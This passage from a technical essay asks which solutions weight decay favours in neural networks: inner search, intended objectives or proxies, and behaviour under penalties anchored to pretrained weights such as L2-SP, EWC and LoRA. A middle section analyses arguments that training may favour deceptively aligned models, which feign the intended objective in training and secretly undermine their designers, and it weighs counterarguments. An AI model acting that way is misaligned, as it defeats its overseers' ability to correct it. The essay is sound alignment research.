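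They also give reasons for doubt. A penalty on running time should work against search, because training could then do better by computing heuristics in advance. And gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it might never build a search algorithm that is useless until most of its parts are in place.

### The objection from limited computation

The 2022 essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* accepts that search programs are often short but argues that training does not select for short programs. It considers a network limited to 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Within these limits, any computation used to compare options is unavailable for running better heuristics.

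Program length doesn't reflect this trade-off. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it at random until it is in order. For 20 different items, this takes about 2.4 billion billion shuffles on average.

The essay allows for exceptions, such as mazes that change at random every time. These have few regularities for heuristics to exploit, so search wastes little computation and a preference for simplicity could be enough to favour it. In the comments, the author adds that training holds computation and memory fixed while selecting for a low L2 norm. If so, we should compare search and heuristics by weight norm rather than program length.

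### The weight norm of a repeated step

Breadth-first search solves a maze by marking the exit, then repeatedly marking every open cell next to a marked one. The player should move to whichever neighbouring cell the search marks first.

A small convolutional block can carry out one round. Let s be the number of marks on a cell and its four neighbours, and let o be 1 for an open cell and 0 for a wall. The cell's new mark is

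max(0, s + 5o − 5) − max(0, s + 5o − 6),

which is 1 if the cell is open and s is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Leaving out the biases, these two neurons have a squared norm of about 22 when balanced, and passing the map of walls on to the next round adds 2. The filter is the same for every cell, so a larger maze doesn't increase the norm, but more rounds might:

| Rounds of search | Squared norm with separate weights for each round | Squared norm with the same weights for every round |
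|---|---|---|
| 10 | 240 | 24 |
| 50 | 1,200 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 24,000 | 24 |

(These figures leave out the weights that read the maze, choose the move and decide when to stop.)

Suppose each heuristic adds 2 to the squared norm. If each of the 50 rounds of search has its own weights, search has a smaller penalty than the heuristics only if the task needs more than 600 heuristics. If the rounds reuse the same weights, search has the smaller penalty if the task needs at least 13. The compactness argument therefore applies to weight decay much more easily in networks that reuse their weights.

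The gap is somewhat smaller in deep networks without residual connections, because heuristics there also need weights in every layer to pass information along.

Transformers apply the same weights at every position in a text, so they can assess options written at different positions without extra copies of the weights. But within a single forward pass, steps that depend on each other need separate layers, which have their own weights.

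A language model that writes out its reasoning runs the same weights again for every new word, and each run can draw on everything written so far. A search carried out in writing therefore needs no more weight norm for 10,000 steps than for 10. The essay's limit of 50 steps applies to a single pass, so it is a much weaker objection for models that reason in writing.

The running time of such a search adds nothing to the weight decay penalty, as in Musat's looped transformers. In practice, developers limit the number of steps, and a search that doesn't finish in time gets its training examples wrong. Within that limit, weight decay doesn't favour the faster method.

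Circuit size, by contrast, includes every repetition. Jacot's weighted penalty for residual networks roughly tracks circuit size, and he notes that choosing the smallest circuit works poorly when the best program runs for much longer than its length would suggest, as a long search does. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimiser, though they call this speculative. Even if they are right, Jacot's networks could still perform search, because his guarantee allows the circuit to be as large as the square of the smallest size.

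Reusing weights also matters for problems longer than any in training. Suppose no training maze needs more than 20 rounds. In a network with separate weights for each round, the weights for round 21 don't improve the fit, so decay shrinks them towards zero and the network fails on longer mazes. A network that reuses its weights can apply them again in round 21, although to solve longer mazes it must also have learned to continue until the search is finished. However, Lan and colleagues showed with recurrent networks that decay doesn't always favour the correct network, even when weights are reused.

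### Answers from the context or from the weights

Varma and colleagues' example from outside arithmetic is a related comparison, between stored answers and in-context learning, a general method that uses examples in the prompt. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled images followed by one to label. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the final image, so the network could copy the right label from the prompt. It could also memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters, because they never changed during training.

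To find out which it did, the researchers gave it prompts whose labels were 0 and 1, assigned at random each time, so memorised labels were useless. Without a penalty on the weights, accuracy on this test faded during runs of up to 50 million steps, even as the training loss kept improving. A moderate L2 penalty prevented this. With a coefficient above 0.0001, accuracy faded again, and the network didn't memorise the labels either.

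They concluded that the in-context solution has the lower norm. This is a reasonable inference from the accuracy curves, but they did not measure the norms of the two solutions.

Their other results show that it matters which weights decay. In-context learning still faded when the penalty covered only the attention layers, but it lasted better when the penalty covered only the small ReLU networks between them, where earlier studies had located stored facts. A penalty on those networks discourages memorising and leaves copying largely unaffected.

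Weight decay can also favour memorising if it falls mainly on the weights that the general method uses. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, used a model with one attention layer followed by a ReLU network. When they penalised the attention layer more heavily than the ReLU network, in-context learning, the general method, appeared and later faded.

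Nguyen and Reddy also found that the network memorised the items' labels when there were far fewer than about 10,000 items, and learned to use the prompt when there were far more. Weight decay can't explain this threshold, although it resembles a critical dataset size. Their usual decay coefficient was 10⁻¹⁰ with a learning rate of 0.01, so a weight would need about a trillion steps to decay noticeably. In their explanation, memorising takes longer when there are more items, and whichever solution develops first removes most of the error from which the other could learn.

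The solution that replaces in-context learning sometimes combines memorisation with information from the prompt. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with only two attention layers, trained on 12,800 characters. Late in training, the model had learned which label belonged to each character but could output that label only if the label appeared somewhere in the prompt. This hybrid solution used nearly the same second layer as in-context learning, so the two solutions shared much of their weight norm.

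They also made in-context learning last without adding a penalty, by using the identical image as the matching example in the prompt instead of another drawing of the same character. This probably worked because an exact match is easier to find. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, also trace the appearance and disappearance of in-context learning to properties of the training data. A lower norm is therefore one of several things that can make a network keep using a general method.

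### Combining known steps

A two-step task is a little closer to the maze. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, trained two-layer transformers to apply two permutations, one after the other, to one of 16 symbols. The permutations came from a fixed set of 8, each of which replaces every symbol with another or sometimes itself. Ali trained the networks on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of permutations and tested them on the other 19.

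A network that memorises the training data needs 720 entries, one for each combination of a symbol and a training pair. A network that applies the permutations in turn needs 128 entries for the first step and, because its two layers have separate weights, another 128 for the second. The general rule is therefore more compact even though the network has to store every permutation twice. (Entries are only a rough guide to weight norm.)

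Accuracy on the unseen pairs was about 15% without weight decay and 91% with a suitable amount throughout training. Three times the best amount brought accuracy back to about chance level.

But timing mattered as much as strength. Ali applied the same total amount of decay during a single quarter of training. Decay in the first quarter left accuracy at 15%, while decay in the middle of training raised it to as much as 93%. A preference for the lowest final norm can't explain this, since the penalty was no longer active when the successful runs ended. Decay seems to have changed which solution the network was moving toward.

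Decay also can't select a solution that training never reaches. Ali's two-layer transformers did not learn the general solution to SCAN, a test of following commands made from familiar words, under any decay schedule tested.

### Is a general method a search?

None of these general methods has to compare options against a goal. Applying two permutations involves no choice, and copying a label only requires finding the matching example. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) splits the weights of a two-layer transformer into components and finds that learning concentrates on four of them. Three work together to copy an answer from the prompt, and the fourth stores memorised associations.

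Some in-context learning may be closer to search. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify examples in a prompt by a form of gradient descent, which many researchers count as search. The objective of that search would be to fit those examples, which is very different from winning a game or finding an exit. Evidence that weight decay preserves in-context learning is therefore weak evidence about whether it favours search for goals like these two.

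People also disagree about what counts as search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* uses the word only for methods that evaluate a number of candidates and return the best. One commenter prefers a broader definition: any method that accepts many kinds of problems and returns good solutions. Human problem-solving fits the broader definition well but the narrower one only loosely, because people may directly evaluate just a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on analogies and on breaking a problem into parts.

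The weight norm that search requires depends on how search is defined. A method that evaluates thousands of candidates one after another needs an enormous norm in a network that doesn't reuse weights. A method that needs only a few well-chosen steps might fit into a single pass at a moderate norm, with heuristics generating the options. Another commenter expects trained networks to end up with this kind of mixture of search and heuristics.

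AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, combines search and heuristics by design. Its programmers wrote the tree search, which calls the same learned network for each new position. That network can also propose moves on its own, in a single pass. One commenter is sure that the network searches even during that single pass. The essay's author doubts this but isn't certain, because the network learned by imitating the results of a search. Its moves alone can't settle the question, since good enough heuristics would choose the same ones. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on the computation inside the network. They warn that this is hard to determine because researchers currently have only limited ways to look inside and no precise general definition of an optimiser.

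## Is the intended objective likely to be the one with the lowest norm?

A network that performs search must have an objective, and even a network made of heuristics may behave as if it had one. Among objectives that fit the training data equally well, the intended one need not have the smallest weight norm, as a network with only two features shows.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of two numbers that its earlier layers have already computed, one measuring the intended feature, with weight w₁, and the other measuring a proxy, with weight w₂. In every training example the intended feature equals 1, the proxy equals 3 and the correct output is 1. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 therefore fits the data.

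With one layer of weights, the sum of squares is smallest at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3, so the proxy supplies 90% of the output. In a two-layer diagonal network, where each feature passes through its own pair of weights, the penalty is 2(|w₁| + |w₂|). Using only the intended feature costs 2, using only the proxy costs 2/3, and mixtures fall in between, so weight decay favours the proxy alone. Both networks go wrong once the features come apart:

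| New input | Correct output | One layer | Two-layer diagonal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended feature 1, proxy 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Intended feature 0, proxy 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Weight decay favours the proxy because its values are larger, so a smaller weight is enough. If the intended feature had the value 3 and the proxy the value 1, weight decay would favour the intended feature just as strongly. The size of the weight needed to use a feature depends on how strongly the network already expresses that feature, not on whether people intended the network to use it.

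A feature can also be strong because many neurons carry it. If nine neurons each carry the proxy with a value of 1, the single layer gives all ten inputs a weight of 0.1, and the proxy again supplies 90% of the output. In the diagonal network, every mixture of the two features has a penalty of 2, so the penalty doesn't favor either one despite the extra copies.

### The case for deception

Hubinger (2022) argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that training may favour deceptively aligned models, which only pretend to share the intended objective. Such a model has a different long-term goal, and it performs well in training so that training won't change that goal before the model can act on it.

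He assumes that the training tasks are varied enough that only a model that fully understands the intended objective can do well. Three kinds of model then behave identically in training: internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptive. An internally aligned model has the intended objective written into it as its own goal. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the designers want and doing that.

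Hubinger splits each model into an understanding of the world, a procedure for making plans and an objective. He assumes the first two are the same in all three models, so only the objective can make one model simpler than another. The internally aligned model has to contain the whole intended objective, which may be long. The corrigibly aligned model needs a reliable pointer to it. The deceptive model can have the simplest possible long-term goal, such as gold coins or paperclips, because its planning procedure works out how to behave as intended during training. If the designers want something more complicated, the first two objectives get longer but the deceptive model's does not.

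Hubinger calls a model simple if the algorithm in its weights takes little code to write down. Musat's theorem links program length to weight norm in looped transformers, but it can't rank programs of similar length by norm. The programs of Hubinger's three models are almost the same length, since they differ only in the objective. If the shared part takes a trillion bits and the intended objective adds a million, the lengths differ by one part in a million. So the theorem gives no reason to think that the deceptive model has the smaller norm.

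Hubinger also considers speed, which counts against deception because a deceptive model has to work out each time that it should play along. He doubts that this will help much. In a translation experiment he cites, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data, and he concludes that training methods that generalise well will favour simplicity over speed. He doesn't claim to know how large the advantage of deception is, but he says a gap of 10 bits might be easy to overcome, while one of 10,000 might require a fundamentally different way of training.

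### The price of a goal the model already understands

A deceptive model needs information about its designers' objective to pretend to share it. Robert Kirk, in a reply to Hubinger's talk, points out that its world model must therefore already contain the intended objective, along with some way of referring to it when planning. An honest model could use that same reference as its goal, with about the same weight norm.

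Carlsmith (2023), in the report *Scheming AIs*, tries to quantify the difference. He prefers to measure simplicity by the number of parameters (weights) that a network uses for an algorithm, since training has to work with those directly. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters on average, so leaving one out would free at most about a millionth of the model's parameters.

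A deceptive model still needs a concept of the intended objective, so it can save only on the parameters that turn an existing concept into a goal. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a million billion), so a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, pointing to an average concept takes about 50 parameters, and a deceptive model could save at most that many by having a goal with a shorter label. He offers this only as a rough guide, and it's also unclear why a complicated concept should be harder to point to than a simple one.

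Counting parameters is closer to weight decay than counting lines of code is, but parameter count and weight decay can still favor different networks. A weight of 0.01 and a weight of 1 each count as one parameter, though the larger one adds 10,000 times as much to the penalty. In the single-layer example, using the proxy alone takes one weight, with a square of 0.111. Weight decay favors a solution with two weights, whose squares add up to 0.1. Parameter count and squared norm match when all the nonzero weights have the same size, as they mostly do in the smallest-norm networks of Musat's theorem. Carlsmith also mentions evidence that random starting weights tend to produce simple functions, and the Levin bound, which predicts this. The bound concerns how often random weights produce a function, not how small the weights can be.

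The point about existing concepts applies to weight decay too, and it can change which objective is cheaper. Suppose that computing the intended feature takes 500 units of squared norm and computing the proxy takes 20. A network trained from scratch on one task would save a lot by learning only the proxy. A language model, though, may already need both concepts to predict text. If it expresses the intended feature with a value of 3 and the proxy with a value of 1, connecting them to the output through a pair of weights adds 2/3 for the intended feature and 2 for the proxy:

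| | Total cost from scratch | Added cost after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Intended feature | 500.67 | 0.67 |
| Proxy | 22 | 2 |

This assumes that later training still needs both concepts. If it doesn't, decay slowly erodes whichever one the model isn't using, and the norm needed to maintain that concept matters again. Pretraining also doesn't guarantee that the model represents the intended concept more strongly than the proxy. For example, a model may have a good concept of honesty but represent what people like to hear more strongly.

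### The price of pretending

Deception takes extra reasoning. According to Carlsmith, a deceptive model has to decide to play along, check whether the time has come to stop, and, in some cases, work out how to secretly undermine its designers in the meantime. For a network that can take up to 10,000 sequential steps per input, he assumes that deciding to play along takes at least ten steps, or 0.1% of the computation. He puts the parameters saved by having a simpler goal at no more than 0.0001% of the total, and guesses that the extra reasoning matters more. He adds that both effects could easily be smaller than the effect of stopping training a little earlier.

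As with search, weight decay penalizes these extra steps only if they need extra weights. Carlsmith notes that the reasoning could take up parameters of its own. A deceptive model might therefore need slightly less norm for its goal but slightly more for its reasoning. Neither amount follows from the theorems about representation cost, so it isn't clear whether the deceptive model's total norm would be lower or higher than that of a model with the intended objective.

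Carlsmith also draws an odd prediction from the simplicity argument. If training selects very strongly for simple goals and the path it takes doesn't matter, a deceptive model should end up with the simplest long-term goal. If that goal were "maximise hydrogen", the model would have it even if its training had been entirely about gold coins. He finds this hard to believe, partly because he doubts that the path can be ignored.

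Weight decay could at least push in that direction. Hubinger observes that once a model is deceptive, its performance no longer depends on its ultimate goal, so gradient descent stops changing that goal, except through regularisation. Decay could then move the weights towards a lower norm, as it does late in grokking. To arrive at hydrogen, the model would need a path through weight space along which the norm kept falling and the loss never rose much, and training would have to last long enough to follow it.

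### Counting goals

Another argument for expecting deception is based on the number of possible goals. A great many long-term goals would lead a model to fake good behavior in training, while only a few goals would lead it to behave well sincerely. If training selected one of these goals at random, the model would usually be deceptive.

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit those examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers on other pairs, yet the network learned to add. Training found a good function even though networks can also represent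 bad ones. In an experiment Belrose and Pope describe, researchers deliberately trained networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. The weights of these networks were often close to those of the good network that ordinary training found.

Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't treat every possible outcome as equally likely, and that spontaneous scheming (their and Carlsmith's word for this kind of deception) has a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less. The first conclusion seems right, judging by the addition example, but the second needs more evidence, since a bias against memorising may not be a bias against deception. The work on circuit efficiency showed that memorising takes more weight norm with every new example. A deceptive model uses the same understanding and the same plan for every example, so the extra norm it requires needn't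 grow with the data.

Belrose and Pope also give a more direct reason. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a deceptive model has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could deceive without being caught. In networks with one hidden layer, this kind of simplicity has a proven link to weight norm through the R-norm. The link is weaker in deep networks, because Jacot's irregularity term depends on the logarithm of the slopes. And if a model already has a strong internal feature for "nobody is checking", later layers can use it to change the model's behaviour without a steep slope.

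They also object to treating a goal as a separate part that training could swap for another. In their view, a network learns many habits, and a goal is a convenient description of how these work together. If so, adding the norm needed for a "goal" to the norm needed for "planning" may be misleading, because weight decay penalizes only the norm of the whole network. Two goals that lead to the same output for every possible input are the same function and have the same representation cost.

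One reply to their essay defends the counting argument by counting programs, or weight settings, instead of functions. If programs have a fixed length, a function with a short description leaves many bits free, so more programs implement a simple function than a complicated one. This count would predict that networks generalise, but it could still favour deception if deceptive goals have shorter descriptions.

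But the solution that more weight settings produce can have the larger norm, so a theorem about the smallest norm can't settle which solution is more common. Suppose one solution needs a single weight between 1.9 and 2.1, and another needs ten weights between 0.4 and 0.6, with all other weights free. With the required weights at the centre of their ranges and the free weights at zero, the sums of squares are 4 and 2.5, so weight decay favours the second solution. If we draw the weights at random from a standard normal distribution, we hit the first solution about once in 92 tries and the second about once in 340 billion.

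*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, compares the dispute to the mathematician Joseph Bertrand's puzzle about how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random, so "random" has no meaning until we specify how the chord is chosen. A commenter objects that human-friendly goals would be rare in almost any space we might choose. The post's author replies that legs would be rare among random strings of DNA that produce clever animals, but evolution produces them all the time. The author still accepts that counting gives some evidence, which seems reasonable. Weight decay is one known part of how training selects an objective, and its effect depends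 on norms that we would have to measure.

### When data and the training path decide

If two solutions have the same norm, as the two ways of completing the film ratings did, weight decay doesn't favor either, and something else must determine which one the network learns. The same is likely when the norms differ only slightly, because weight decay acts slowly and training can end before the difference has an effect.

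Even a large difference in norm can give way to a few well-chosen examples. In the single-layer example, suppose that in 2% of the training data the proxy is 0 while the intended feature and the correct output are still 1. Only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 fits everything, with a sum of squares of 1 instead of 0.1. With squared error and a penalty of λ(w₁² + w₂²), the best weights give these results:

| λ | Proxy's share of the output when both features are present | Output when the proxy is missing (correct: 1) |
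|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5% | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 32% | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 76% | 0.24 |

The 2% of examples are enough to make the network rely on the intended feature when decay is weak, but strong decay favors smaller weights even if they cause errors on those examples.

CoinRun is the best-known case of this kind. Cobbe and colleagues, who introduced the game in 2018, found that an L2 penalty helped agents do better on levels they hadn't seen. But the coin was at the right-hand end of those levels too, so an agent that simply ran right could score as well as one that was seeking the coin. The scores therefore couldn't be used to tell whether L2 had also pushed agents towards the coin or away from it. The two goals could be distinguished only when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. Moving it in a few training levels was enough to make agents much less likely to run right and ignore it.

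Hubinger uses CoinRun to explain why he doesn't expect deception to go away with better data. Moving the coin teaches an agent that the coin matters. A deceptive agent would also learn this, and would collect coins for its own reasons.

Tests that separate the features, including Brown and Young's newer maze experiments, show which feature an agent follows. An experiment must also vary the weight decay to show how much of that preference comes from weight norm.

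The training path can produce the same preference without weight decay. In the single-layer example without decay or separating data, gradient descent from zero changes w₂ three times as fast as w₁ and arrives at 0.1 and 0.3, the weights that decay favours. In the diagonal network, if all four weights start at 0.1, the proxy supplies about 97% of the output after training. Someone who saw only the trained networks might well attribute the preference to weight decay by mistake.

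To isolate the effect of decay, suppose earlier training has left the single layer at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, using only the intended feature. The layer already fits the ambiguous data perfectly, so without decay its weights would not change. Very weak decay moves them towards w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3 while keeping the fit perfect. By the time an unused weight would have decayed to 37% of its starting value, the proxy supplies 57% of the output.

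Hubinger's other argument for deception also concerns the path training takes, and doesn't depend on norms. Early in training, he expects a model to have rough proxies for the intended objective and a growing understanding of the world. Perfecting the proxies gives smaller and smaller improvements. A shorter route would be to extend a proxy the model already has, from getting gold coins in this episode to getting them forever. The model would then plan to do whatever training rewards. Kirk doubts that this step is so short, because a model must be able to think about the distant future before it can care about it, and an honest goal might develop earlier.

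### Measuring which objective is cheaper

For two particular objectives and a particular architecture, an experiment could compare the norms directly:

1. Train several networks to pursue each objective, using extra examples that separate the two.
2. Remove those examples and continue with weak decay on the data where both objectives agree, until the norm stops falling. Use plain gradient descent, so that decay really is a penalty on squared weights.
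3. Test each network on separating examples that it never trains on, and set aside any network that has changed its objective.
4. Compare the squared norms at equal training loss, leaving out weights whose size a normalisation layer cancels.

Training may get stuck before it reaches the smallest possible norm, so each result is only an upper limit, and the comparison needs many different starting weights. If many of the networks set aside in step 3 switch from the intended objective to the proxy and none switch back, the proxy probably has the lower norm, much as ungrokking suggested that memorised answers did. For a pretrained model, every run should start from the same weights and keep some of the original text in the training data. The model then still needs both concepts, and the comparison measures only the norm that each objective adds.

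To measure how much the difference matters in ordinary training, researchers would then vary the strength of weight decay, hold the effective learning rate fixed, and count how often the network learns each objective.

Step 3 is the difficult one for deceptive models. Hubinger suggests honeypots, staged opportunities to misbehave, and expects them to expose some early deceptive models but to stop working once models can recognise them. Researchers could build a deceptive model on purpose and measure its norm, but a model that became deceptive by itself might have quite different weights. To check a model's objective without relying on its behaviour, researchers would have to read it from the network's internals, which Hubinger considers the most important unsolved problem in the field.

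## What does fine-tuning prefer when it is penalised for leaving the pretrained weights?

Ordinary weight decay pulls weights towards zero even when training starts from a pretrained model, so it slowly erodes abilities that the new data don't use. Fine-tuning can instead penalise the distance from the pretrained weights θ₀:

L(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖².

(L is the loss again.) The representation cost then gives way to a matching cost, the smallest squared move from θ₀ that produces a function f:

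M(f) = min ‖θ − θ₀‖² over all θ with f_θ = f.

As before, training in effect minimises L(f) + λM(f) over functions. M(f) is now zero for the pretrained model's function, faults included, rather than for the zero function as under ordinary decay.

In the earlier network with two features, the intended feature is always 1, the proxy is always 3 and the correct output is 1. Ordinary decay favoured a weight of 0.1 on the intended feature and 0.3 on the proxy. Under the new penalty, fine-tuning leaves the pretrained weights unchanged if they already fit the data. This is true of the weights 1 and 0, which use only the intended feature, and of 0 and 1/3, which use only the proxy.

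The squared-distance penalty for changing the function depends on the pretrained weights as well as the pretrained function. A ReLU neuron with weights (1, 6) has slope 6, and setting its first weight to zero switches it off with a penalty of 1. A neuron with weights (√6, √6) computes the same function, but switching it off incurs a penalty of 6.

### The L2-SP penalty

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, call this penalty L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". A new classification task usually needs a new last layer, which has no pretrained weights to return to. They therefore use two terms:

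(α/2)‖w_S − w_S⁰‖² + (β/2)‖w_N‖².

Here w_S are the weights shared with the pretrained network, w_S⁰ are their pretrained values, and w_N are the weights of the new layer, which get ordinary weight decay.

They pretrained image classifiers on a large set of objects or scenes and fine-tuned them on smaller sets. To measure forgetting, they put the original last layer back and tested the network on its old task:

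| New task | Accuracy, ordinary decay | Accuracy, L2-SP | Points lost on old task, ordinary decay | Points lost, L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 | 3.6 |

Every run began at the pretrained weights, so starting there was not enough to preserve the old abilities. On the object task, L2-SP improved accuracy more when there were fewer images.

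A simplified calculation by Li and colleagues explains the difference. Suppose the loss is a quadratic bowl whose curvature in some direction is h. L2-SP then gives the weight in that direction the value

h/(h + α) × (best value for the new task) + α/(h + α) × (pretrained value),

while ordinary decay leaves out the second term. Let the pretrained value be 2, the new task's best value 3 and α = 1. For h = 9, L2-SP gives 2.9 and ordinary decay 2.7. For h = 0.1, where the new data hardly care about the weight, L2-SP gives 2.09 and ordinary decay 0.27. The old task may still need that weight.

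*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports similar damage in a network that reconstructs images and is fine-tuned on one part of an image at a time. Adding ordinary L2 regularisation during fine-tuning increased forgetting, probably because degrading the reconstruction of the rest of the image was the easiest way to shrink the weights.

### Weighting by importance

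Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes some weights harder to move than others:

(λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)².

Fᵢ estimates the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in weight i alters the model's predicted probabilities on the old data. Suppose the new task needs two weights to change by a total of 1. L2-SP changes each by 0.5. If their F values are 100 and 1, EWC changes the first by about 0.01 and the second by about 0.99.

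EWC also removes the odd dependence on scale in the single neuron. If we measure importance by the squared effect on the output for an input of 1, the weights (1, 6) have importances 36 and 1, and the weights (√6, √6) both have importance 6. The penalty for switching the neuron off by setting either weight to zero is then 36 in both cases, leaving out the factor λ/2.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, weighting by importance didn't improve accuracy on the new tasks, but it reduced the drop in accuracy on the old ones slightly further, to between 3.2 and 4.9 points. The estimate of importance also depends on which old data it uses, so an ability that those data never exercise looks unimportant.

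Protecting some weights more than others may matter more in language models. A token's output embedding is the set of weights that turns the model's internal state into a score for that token. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) describes experiments in which forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings of tokens that rarely appear in the new text. Raising Adam's constant ε for the output layer alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven stable configurations. A uniform penalty strong enough to protect those embeddings would also hold back every other weight.

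### Capping the distance

Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, set a maximum distance γ for each layer instead of a penalty. If an ordinary training step takes a layer's weights to Ŵ, they replace these with

W⁰ + (Ŵ − W⁰)/max(1, ‖Ŵ − W⁰‖/γ).

With a limit of γ = 2, a layer that has moved 5 units from its pretrained weights keeps only 40% of the change, while a layer within the limit keeps all of it. So a cap, unlike a penalty, doesn't favour smaller moves over larger ones until a layer reaches the limit.

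On aircraft images, one network reached 51.8% accuracy without regularisation, 60.2% with L2-SP and 69.6% with the cap. On a set of everyday objects, the cap scored 78.5% against 79.9% for L2-SP, but its average rank across seven datasets was clearly better. A second cap, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to each neuron's incoming weights, ranked better still for this network. Very small caps made the networks underfit.

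Gouk and colleagues conclude that caps work better than penalties. But they trained with Adam, which rescales the gradient of a penalty in the loss and leaves a cap unchanged, so part of the difference may come from the optimiser.

### Low-rank adapters

Developers often fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a pretrained matrix W₀ and trains a correction to it:

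W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, B is m × r and A is r × n, where r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, this means training 65,536 weights instead of about 16.8 million. A starts at random values and B at zero, so the model starts exactly at W₀.

*On the Duality between Gradient Transformations and Adapters* (2025) notes that software libraries usually apply weight decay only to the trainable weights. With LoRA, decay therefore shrinks the adapter matrices A and B, which pulls the model's weights back towards the pretrained weights θ₀. In full fine-tuning, the same setting pulls the weights towards zero.

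BA is a two-layer linear network, so for any update Δ of rank at most r, the smallest ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² that produces Δ is twice its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (Jang, Lee and Ryu, 2024) uses this to show that an L2 penalty on A and B amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on the update.

If Δ = BA has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), its singular values are 3 and 1. With B = Δ and A the identity, the squared entries of A and B sum to 10 + 2 = 12. Splitting each singular value evenly, so that A and B each get its square root, lowers the sum to its minimum, 2 × (3 + 1) = 8.

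Now suppose this Δ would be the best update for the new task, and the loss is half the squared distance from it. With a penalty of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), decay subtracts 1 from each singular value, leaving 2 and 0. The update becomes the matrix whose entries are all 1, which has rank one. If we trained the whole matrix with an L2-SP penalty of ½‖W − W₀‖², the update would have rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). L2-SP halves both directions of change, while decay on the adapter removes the weaker one completely. (The preference for low rank applies only to the update. W₀ + BA can still have full rank.)

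Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, added an explicit nuclear-norm penalty to full fine-tuning to measure how strongly it limits rank. For a small language model learning to classify sentiment, the highest rank of any update was 749 without the penalty, 107 at λ = 0.001, 5 at λ = 0.005 and 1 at λ = 0.1.

*Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) reports that stronger weight decay on adapters in GPT-2 lowered the ratio of the update's nuclear norm to its Frobenius norm. This ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix and √r for a matrix with r equal singular values, so the updates were moving towards low rank. Decay has a different effect in the adapter that *GPart* (2026) proposes, where decay on the trainable weights is exactly a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights θ₀.

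Decoupled weight decay shrinks the LoRA update BA about twice as fast as it would shrink a single matrix. Each step multiplies both factors by 1 − αλ, where α is now the learning rate, so their product is multiplied by (1 − αλ)². *LoRA-Muon* (2026) restores the usual rate by multiplying each factor by √(1 − αλ).

### General abilities and safety training

Restricting updates to low rank doesn't reliably stop a language model from forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that LoRA reduces forgetting but makes the model worse at the new task. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that LoRA sometimes damages earlier abilities about as much as full fine-tuning does. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that a low learning rate already favours keeping the pretrained model's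 features, so a fair test of any penalty has to control for the learning rate.

For safety training, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested EWC directly. They trained Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on harmless data for three tasks. They compared EWC with ordinary fine-tuning and with a replay method, which keeps some safety examples in the training data and penalises changes to the model's outputs on them. Each cell gives the success rate of harmful requests, followed by the score on the new task:

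| New task | Ordinary fine-tuning | EWC | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 66.0%, 24.8% | 44.8%, 23.8% | 0.5%, 22.0% |
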